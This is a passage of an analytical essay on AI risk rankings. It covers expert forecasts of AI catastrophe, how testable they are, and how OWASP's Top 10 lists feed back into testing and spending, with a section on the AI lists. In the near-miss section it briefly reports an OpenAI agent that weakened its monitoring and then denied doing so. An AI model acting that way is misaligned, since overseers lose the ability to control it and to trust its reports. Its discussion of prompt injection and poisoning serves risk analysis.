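The mean treats the five levels as evenly spaced, although the financial thresholds mostly rise a hundredfold from one level to the next. Suppose risk A is certain to cause a $5 billion loss (level 4), while risk B has an even chance of causing a loss of $200 billion (level 5) or $100,000 (level 2). Risk A ranks higher because its mean severity is 4 and risk B's is 3.5, but risk B's expected loss is about $100 billion, 20 times risk A's.

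Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard that advises organisations to prioritise risks by impact weighted by likelihood, but their severity ranking doesn't quite do that. The chance of catastrophic harm is a better guide to the worst outcomes, though it ignores harm below level 5.

#### What mitigations change

When experts assumed mitigations, their mean severity rating fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 for every risk, but the ranking by probability of catastrophe changed. Competitive dynamics fell to 7%, while environmental harm, which isn't in the top five, was at 12%, the same as dangerous capabilities. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A risk's rank therefore depends partly on what the experts expected governments and companies to do.

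#### Severity and top concerns

Each expert also saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%), then dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not by this measure.

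Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks outside their own field because those risks were prominent, or may have cared about harms that the severity scale misses. Both explanations seem plausible for overreliance. Someone who slowly loses the ability to work or make friends without a chatbot is harmed, but the harm is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. An organisation choosing between the two rankings should first decide whether it wants to prevent the largest disasters or the harms that experts worry about most.

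### What the percentages measure

Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about one in five events given a 20% chance happens. But they also say many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a comparison that is persuasive only if the 10% is roughly right.

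The study gives several reasons its figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and these panelists rated only the risks closest to their own work. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The study reports means, which a few high answers can raise, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. If nine experts say 5% and one says 90%, the mean is 13.5% but the median is 5%.

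The categories are also broad, and some overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons and one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong there or under dangerous capabilities, so two of the top five risks may partly be the same.

Another survey suggests that the Delphi panel was unusually pessimistic, or at least answering a broader question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event occurred, experts gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Together these figures imply about a 16% chance by 2031. That is lower than the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the survey's threshold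 of 50 deaths is far below the panel's threshold of a million.

The two surveys differ in other ways. The Delphi scale counts intangible harms such as the loss of democracy, and it doesn't specify whether financial losses must come from one event or can build up over five years. For some risks, the outcome could depend on whether losses are added up. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so five such years would pass $100 billion. Anyone scoring the fraud forecast in 2030 would have to decide whether to add up the years and how much of the loss to attribute to AI.

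### Why a quiet few years would prove little

Even with perfect definitions, the absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence against the panel's estimates. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 21.5% over five years, and the risk is constant from year to year. The annual risk is then 1 − 0.785^(1/5), or about 4.7%. The chance of no such catastrophe is about 86% over three years and 78.5% over five.

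Suppose a sceptic puts the five-year risk at 1%, and an observer initially considers the panel and the sceptic equally likely to be right. After three years without a catastrophe, the observer should favour the sceptic by only 53% to 47%, and after five years by 56% to 44%. At the panel's rate, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would fall below 5% only after about 62 years. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the panel, but it would come too late for the warning to help.

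The order of the list is even harder to test. Researchers would need to observe each risk over about 290 five-year periods to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 21.5% risk from a 12.8% risk with a conventional statistical test.

The estimates are easier to test as a group, because experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of reaching 2030 without any catastrophe would be 0.9^18, or 15%. But a single AI-designed epidemic could count under several of them. If the smaller risks caused catastrophes only when the largest did, the probability of no catastrophe would be 78.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, so there is no combined forecast to test.

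Rare, severe harms cause the same problem for any ranking based on incident counts. In a hypothetical example, AI-assisted scams cause 1,000 losses of $10,000 a year, or $10 million in all, while another risk has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The second risk has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, 100 times as much. Yet in 99 years out of 100, even a complete database would show 1,000 incidents of the first and none of the second.

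### Should rankings wait for incidents?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes growing calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. For rankings, that would mean putting documented harms first. This has advantages, because spending on a danger that never materialises leaves less for people already being harmed, and early rules can lock in measures that don't work. The software record also supports it, since in 2022 the weaknesses with the most known exploited flaws were a better guide to later attacks than the top of MITRE's formula-based list. Putting documented harms first also avoids the problem with OWASP's defence of its ranking of prompt injection, a defence that hardly any incident count could disprove.

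Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard leads to "systematic neglect of certain risks". They point to debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when demands for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. Casper also co-authored the Delphi study, so the two works aren't fully independent.

The two historical cases Casper and colleagues cite support expert rankings less than they may seem to. In both, researchers had measurements of harm that industry disputed. No such measurements exist for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and the experts may be wrong. But Casper and colleagues want regulators to begin by making companies and governments look for evidence, not by trusting experts. People who favour the incident record could accept that too, though the two sides would still disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing.

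*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a partial answer by counting simulations, adversarial tests and experience from other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. The case for this is strongest where a first incident could kill many people, and much weaker for fraud or deepfakes, where incidents are common enough to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly separates harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, for which evidence is now robust, from risks where governments face an "evidence dilemma" and must choose between acting early and waiting. A single ranking of all 24 risks does not show this difference in evidence.

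### How well people have forecast AI so far

Nobody can score the Delphi panel until 2030, but several groups have scored other forecasts about AI. In a 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted dangers to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts from 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters predicted when AI would reach certain capabilities.

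| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% (specialists), 2.3% (superforecasters) | It did, in July 2025 |
| AI matches a top team on a virology test | Most said after 2030 | April 2025 |
| Best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
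| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OpenAI raises its chemical and biological risk level to "high" in 2025 | 30% | It did |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem in 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI's abilities than overestimated them, sometimes by years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes similar underestimates in an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, although machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year. But Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon.

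We can't tell from these results whether experts underestimate harm. Most of the resolved questions concern test scores or money, and powerful AI could still cause little damage if its users and defenders adapt. On the one question about public alarm, the outcome was well below the forecast. Across all the topics in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Most forecasters expected a few years to pass without such events anyway, which weakens the case a sceptic might make from this result for discounting the Delphi panel's percentages.

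The tournament offers some support for pooling opinions, since the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But the results don't show whose forecasts of catastrophe to believe. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the resolved questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

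### Checks that could come sooner

#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses can test a forecast quickly if they are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose experts expected one catastrophe for every 100 near misses. If they put the risk of a catastrophe at just under 5% a year, they would expect about five near misses a year, and the probability of a year with none would be less than 1%. Three years without a near miss would be nearly impossible, while three years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 86%.

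No one knows the ratio for AI, and few organisations collect the data. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. The AI Incident Database accepts near-miss reports, but the definitions used by the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and the EU's AI Act generally require actual harm.

California's law goes further by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls outside a test, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt. Such a rule could be useful in cases like that of the OpenAI agent that weakened its monitoring and then denied doing so, although whether that case met the law's threshold would depend on how much danger it created. Several years of such reports would at least show whether near misses were becoming more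 common relative to the number of tasks agents carried out.

#### Capability tests

A forecast of catastrophe usually depends on a series of steps, and researchers can test the early ones. The median expert in the biosecurity study put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. The test consists of questions about solving problems in laboratory experiments, and OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025.

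That result showed that the experts' timetable was wrong, but it did not confirm their 1.5% estimate. A model may answer questions about experiments well without enabling a novice to carry them out. The next test would compare how often people with and without AI help complete the laboratory work, using harmless organisms. The experts also expected safeguards to reduce the risk. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25% a year, falling to 0.4% if AI companies blocked attempts to bypass their safeguards and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. A ranking based only on the capability test would not account for that reduction.

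#### Questions with an answer next year

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away that give more weight to people who forecast well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

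Questions about harm would be more useful for checking a risk ranking, and some already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2028, they expected $35 billion and $50 billion, respectively. These forecasts have a date and a public source to check them against, but the totals include crimes that don't involve AI, so a high total wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

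The weighting is harder to justify because short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament wasn't associated with any particular view of long-term risk. Short-term questions may work better as tests of the reasons behind a ranking. In the Delphi study, one expert supported a warning about misalignment by predicting that by 2030 leading models could complete 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks on their own, enabling sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Researchers can measure the length of tasks that models can complete every few months, and separately count how often attackers use AI in such attacks.

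## How a ranked list changes testing, spending and the next list

Publishing a risk ranking can change the records that researchers later use to check it. The worry about the web Top 10 is that it directs attention in a loop:

1. OWASP lists a category.
2. Standards bodies and buyers ask for protection against it.
3. Scanner makers and trainers cover it.
4. Testers find more of it.
5. Their findings help to keep it in the next edition.

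A problem that isn't on the list would get less testing, which would leave little data to justify adding it. The documents on each step mostly show that it happens, and rarely how large its effect is.

### From the list to standards and tools

The payment card industry went furthest in turning the list into a rule. The original draft of PCI DSS, its security standard for organisations that handle card data, required companies to test all their web-facing applications for the Top 10 vulnerabilities, according to SC Magazine.

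In a 2005 mailing-list thread, one participant warned that novice companies would use the OWASP list as a yardstick for testing, and noted that companies already cited their PCI results after a breach. Ali, in *OWASP Top Ten*, replied that OWASP couldn't require any website to follow the list, so nobody could use it as a scapegoat.

The card industry could require companies to follow OWASP's list. Version 1.2.1 of PCI DSS included ten items from OWASP's guidance and noted that if OWASP updated the guidance, "the current version must be used for these requirements". Coates (2009) explained in *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10* that the card rules would therefore change as soon as OWASP released its next edition. That edition added unvalidated redirects, according to SecurityWeek's *OWASP Proposes New Vulnerabilities for 2017 Top 10*. On Coates's reading, OWASP's volunteers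 had therefore required companies that handle cards to defend against a flaw that caused none of the 50 large breaches Snyk later classified.

The current rules are less closely tied to the list. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) has its own list of attacks that developers must guard against. It includes cross-site request forgery and attacks on memory buffers, which no longer have their own entries on the web Top 10. Companies must also guard against any other flaws they themselves rate as high risk.

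The same standard requires yearly security training for developers who write a company's own software. Secure Code Warrior's *PCI DSS 4.0 will be here sooner than you think* recommends starting that training with the Top 10. Secure Code Warrior sells such training, so it benefits from both the rule and the list.

Scanner makers have a similar incentive. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Requirement 6.6 Code Reviews and Application Firewalls* tells companies to confirm that a tool can test for the common web vulnerabilities before they rely on it. Tenable, an OWASP sponsor, says it added checks to its Nessus scanner specifically to find the listed risks. Rapid7's *Find, Fix, and Report OWASP Top 10 Vulnerabilities in InsightAppSec* (2022) announced a scanning template and a report based on the 2021 categories. Bug bounty sites, which pay outside researchers for finding flaws, also sort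 their findings by the Top 10, according to TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update*.

Vendors clearly spent money on covering the list. We don't know how much their customers spent because of it or what they would have bought otherwise, so there is no direct evidence that the list diverts budgets from better uses.

### What tools can and can't find

In September 2021, the month the new OWASP Top Ten came out, Contrast Security (2021) advertised a platform that "detects and prevents against OWASP Top Ten risks" and produces compliance reports automatically. OWASP discourages vendors from claiming full coverage, because "it's simply untrue". Insecure design, for example, is beyond most forms of testing. A code scanner can detect that a program keeps no logs, but checking whether anyone acts on logs requires interviews and a review of how staff handled past incidents. Testers may also set off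 alarms only in a test environment, which companies rarely monitor the way they monitor live systems.

Broad categories make it easy to support a claim of coverage. A scanner with one working test in each of the 2025 edition's ten categories could be listed on a buyer's form as covering all ten, while testing for only 4% of the 248 weaknesses they contain.

Access control is hard to test for a different reason. Jeff Williams, who created the list, says in longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* that everyone tries to build their own access controls because most applications have specialised needs. A scanner can detect an SQL error in almost any program, but it can't determine which employees should see which records. OWASP said in 2017 that it had little data on authorisation flaws, yet access control rose from fifth to first in the next edition. Better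 tests may have contributed, but OWASP also collected data on many more weaknesses for that edition, so we can't credit the rise to testing alone.

In the 2025 edition, OWASP says the contributed results are "largely limited to what the industry can test for in an automated fashion". It blames "challenges in testing" for the scarcity of supply chain failures in its data and hopes that testing will catch up. Injection is among the most tested categories after more than twenty years on the list. Supply chain failures would have ranked lower if OWASP had used only the number of affected applications, because they are hard to test for, but the survey of practitioners gave them another way onto the list.

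### How findings return to the list

*OWASP Top 10 2017* (Johansson, 2018), a presentation based on material from the project's leader, Andrew van der Stock, shows the last two steps of the loop. It calls XML external entities, a new entry that year, one of the most under-tested issues. It tells testers to update their tools and scanning policies to match the new list, then asks them to donate their statistics for the next one.

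OWASP has used incidence rates since 2017, which weakens the loop somewhat. If testers check ten times as many applications with the same tool, they will find about ten times as many flaws, but the share of applications affected will stay about the same. Better tests can still raise the measured share. Suppose 20% of applications have a certain flaw and scanners catch a quarter of the cases, so the measured incidence is 5%. If OWASP lists the flaw and vendors improve their scanners to catch three-quarters of cases, the measured incidence rises to 15%, although no application has become less safe.

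Developers who read the list may also fix the flaw. If they fix it in two-thirds of the affected applications, the measured incidence falls back to 5%, and the published figures don't show the large improvement. The loop can therefore move an entry up the list or off it, depending on whether tests improve faster than code.

OWASP thought it saw both in 2013, when authentication flaws rose and request forgery fell.

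Data from outside the scanning companies could help check the prevalence figures. Late in the work on the 2017 edition, the bug bounty company Bugcrowd supplied results that agreed with the other prevalence data, according to OWASP (2017). Bounty programmes pay only for validated flaws, so false alarms from scanners can't explain the agreement. But bounty hunters may still look first for the best-known categories, so the two sources may share a bias.

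### The 2017 dispute

In spring 2017, OWASP published a draft list with two new entries, including "insufficient attack protection". OWASP's reason, quoted in NetSPI's *Application Self Protection*, was that most applications lacked basic means to detect, prevent and respond to attacks.

One remedy for that problem is runtime application self-protection, software that works inside an application and blocks attacks as they happen. Contrast Security sold such a product. Its founder and chief technology officer, Williams, had led the Top 10 with Dave Wichers since it began. The other new entry concerned poorly protected APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Contrast Security promoted its products for that too, writing that its testing tool "works perfectly" for finding API flaws.

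Critics said the entries amounted to "failure to buy a tool", a phrase from Johansson's slides, and that the advice came from a vendor that was setting the standard. Waratek, a rival company, argued that lacking a particular product isn't a vulnerability, and that even the appearance of a conflict of interest would damage the list's credibility. Its objection carries extra weight because Waratek also sold runtime protection and could have profited from the entry.

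In *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams (2017) replied that more than 20 vendors sold runtime protection and that free projects offered similar defences. He wrote that Contrast Security gained far more from long-standing entries such as SQL injection. He also noted that the project had added entries before to get ahead of problems, and that critics had made similar accusations in 2013.

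A conflict of interest remains despite these fair points about motive, because a company that profits from most of the list has an interest in all of it. A senior OWASP employee, writing for OWASP (2017), found no breach of the rules and noted that every edition has "perceived winners and losers" among vendors.

Williams and Wichers soon handed the project to van der Stock. CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017) reported that the first draft had led to accusations of corruption and nepotism on Twitter. Besides introducing the survey, OWASP then made several changes:

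- The project must always have at least two unrelated leaders.
- The team publishes its data and analysis, along with a record of suggested changes and how it dealt with them.
- Developers should be able to follow the advice "without recourse to paid tools or services", as the new leaders wrote in their plan for OWASP (2017).

OWASP replaced the two disputed entries with two chosen through a survey. One of these, insufficient logging and monitoring, was open to the same objection as the draft entry on attack protection. OWASP admitted that many people considered it a missing control instead of a weakness, but kept it because practitioners had voted for it and breaches were taking so long to detect. The survey also left room for discretion. In October, van der Stock told CyberScoop that its two additions would be exposure of personal information and deserialisation, but by November logging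 had replaced exposure of personal information.

The changes made vendors' influence easier to see but didn't end it. Van der Stock worked for Synopsys, which supplied data for the 2017 edition, and Contrast Security contributed in 2025. A company that donates data can't write an entry by itself, but its tools help determine which flaws OWASP can count.

### Did the listed flaws become rarer?

If the loop works to everyone's benefit, flaws should become less common after years on the list. OWASP made its strongest claim of this kind when it announced the 2017 edition, saying that the share of applications with request forgery flaws had fallen from about 100% in 2007 to under 5%, and calling this a sign of the list's success. But it said in the same passage that there was no data on the flaw in 2007, so the first figure can only be an estimate. It also credited modern frameworks, without showing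 that the list prompted their defences.

OWASP's editions contain no series of incidence figures that would show a trend for SQL injection or cross-site scripting. The ratings in its formula are a crude substitute. OWASP rated injection as "common" in both 2010 and 2017, so any decline was too small to change a three-step rating. It rated cross-site scripting above "widespread" in 2010 and as "widespread" in 2017, but by then the scale had no higher step. In 2025 it described SQL injection as low in frequency and cross-site scripting as high, which would fit a decline in the first and little decline in the second. These ratings and descriptions can't establish either trend, because they cover whole periods and are based on different data and methods.

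Van der Stock was hopeful about cross-site scripting in 2017 because frameworks such as React and Ruby on Rails had begun to resist it, though he noted that a lot of vulnerable code remained. The security researcher Katie Moussouris was gloomier, telling CyberScoop that many categories had been on the list since 2003 and that each generation of web developers was making the same mistakes. But a flaw's long stay on the list is weak evidence for her claim about developers. A ranking shows only relative positions, so if every type of flaw became half as common, the order by incidence wouldn't change.

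OWASP could settle part of this with little extra work. For the 2025 edition, it asked contributors how many applications they had tested each year since 2021 and how many had each weakness. It could use the annual figures from contributors that kept the same tests throughout to check whether SQL injection or cross-site scripting had declined recently.

To show that the list caused a decline, researchers would have to compare listed flaws with ones that narrowly missed the list. In 2017, XML external entities narrowly beat unvalidated redirects for a place on it. If the list changes behaviour, XML external entities should then have declined faster than unvalidated redirects among applications built on the same frameworks. A single pair wouldn't prove much, but other editions of the OWASP list had narrow misses too. Without such a comparison, nobody can say whether the list has made web applications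 safer, or by how much.

### The same links for AI lists

The AI lists have gone through the early steps of the loop much faster. OWASP published its agent list in December 2025, and companies such as Auth0 and Palo Alto Networks wrote guides to its categories. Another vendor's guide, Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, says that mapping a company's controls to OWASP's AI list helps its leaders "measure coverage". This has the same weakness as a scanner report that ticks off all ten categories, because a company can have one control in every category and still miss most of the problems each category covers.

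OWASP reported in a press release on 2 September 2026 that readers had downloaded its new LLM list more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours. The edition maps its entries to guidance from NIST, to the CWE catalogue and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. A separate "crosswalk" connects OWASP's guidance with other security and compliance frameworks. OWASP also expanded its directory of commercial AI security products, which now has a section on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

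These mappings save work for a company that already follows NIST's guidance and wants to know where prompt injection fits. They also carry OWASP's choice of categories into other documents. OWASP puts persistent memory poisoning under prompt injection, for example. A red-teaming product could therefore report that it tests for prompt injection without ever checking what an agent stores between sessions, and a buyer who asked only about the ten headings wouldn't notice.

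Of these effects, the one on procurement has the least evidence. The press release gives no example of a buyer or regulator making the LLM list a condition of a contract, as PCI DSS once did with the web list. It does show how quickly a ranking becomes spending advice. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the list, says there that excessive agency's rise to third place "tells enterprises where to start", and recommends limiting what a deceived agent can reach. The advice may well be good, but Zenity, as a vendor, would have had reason to give it wherever excessive agency ranked.

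The conflict of interest resembles the one in 2017. The LLM list's founder works for a security company, and the project gained four industry sponsors with the September announcement. Nobody has shown that these ties affected the ranking. OWASP could address much of the suspicion by publishing the employers of the roughly 29 people who scored the risks and showing whether the ranking changes without the scores of those who sell AI security products.

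The final step may also be stronger for AI than it was for the web. Contributors to the web list report their findings using CWE, a catalogue of weaknesses that MITRE maintains independently of OWASP. For the 2026 LLM list, Lambros and Wilson sorted incidents directly into 20 categories that OWASP's working group drew up. A type of failure outside those categories could not rise in the ranking, however common it was.

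Automated testing could further bias the LLM list. A red-teaming tool can send a chatbot thousands of malicious prompts overnight, whereas detecting tampering with a model's training data usually requires access to that data. If a future edition uses test results as the web list does, those results will probably contain many prompt injections and few cases of data poisoning, regardless of what attackers are doing. OWASP has published three editions of the LLM list since 2023, so this bias could feed back into the list within a year or two, while the web list's editions are now about four years apart.

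### The case for a short list

Tony Sager of the non-profit Center for Internet Security defended the short format during the 2017 dispute. He told CyberScoop that anyone can list every possible vulnerability, and that the hard part is getting specialists to agree on ten. He said exhaustive lists mostly confuse people, an effect he calls "the fog of more".

OWASP's documents offer some support for this. OWASP recommends a much fuller standard, the Application Security Verification Standard, for almost every use except raising awareness. Yet in 2017 the new leaders described the Top 10 as the document that people downloaded, cited and used most. OWASP calls adopting it "perhaps the most effective first step" towards a culture of writing secure code. Downloads show that a short list gets attention, but not what readers do afterwards.

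The value of that attention depends on what readers would have done without the list. A small company with no security staff might have tested nothing, so it would gain from almost any ten sensible entries in any order. A company that already tests its software could end up worse off if it moved effort from the flaws its attackers use to the ones at the top of the list.

The argument for brevity also doesn't justify any particular order. MITRE's ranking of weaknesses that attackers have exploited also has ten entries, so it is just as easy to remember. But it includes memory errors, which most web developers seldom have to deal with in their own code, so a web team would need a version limited to web applications.
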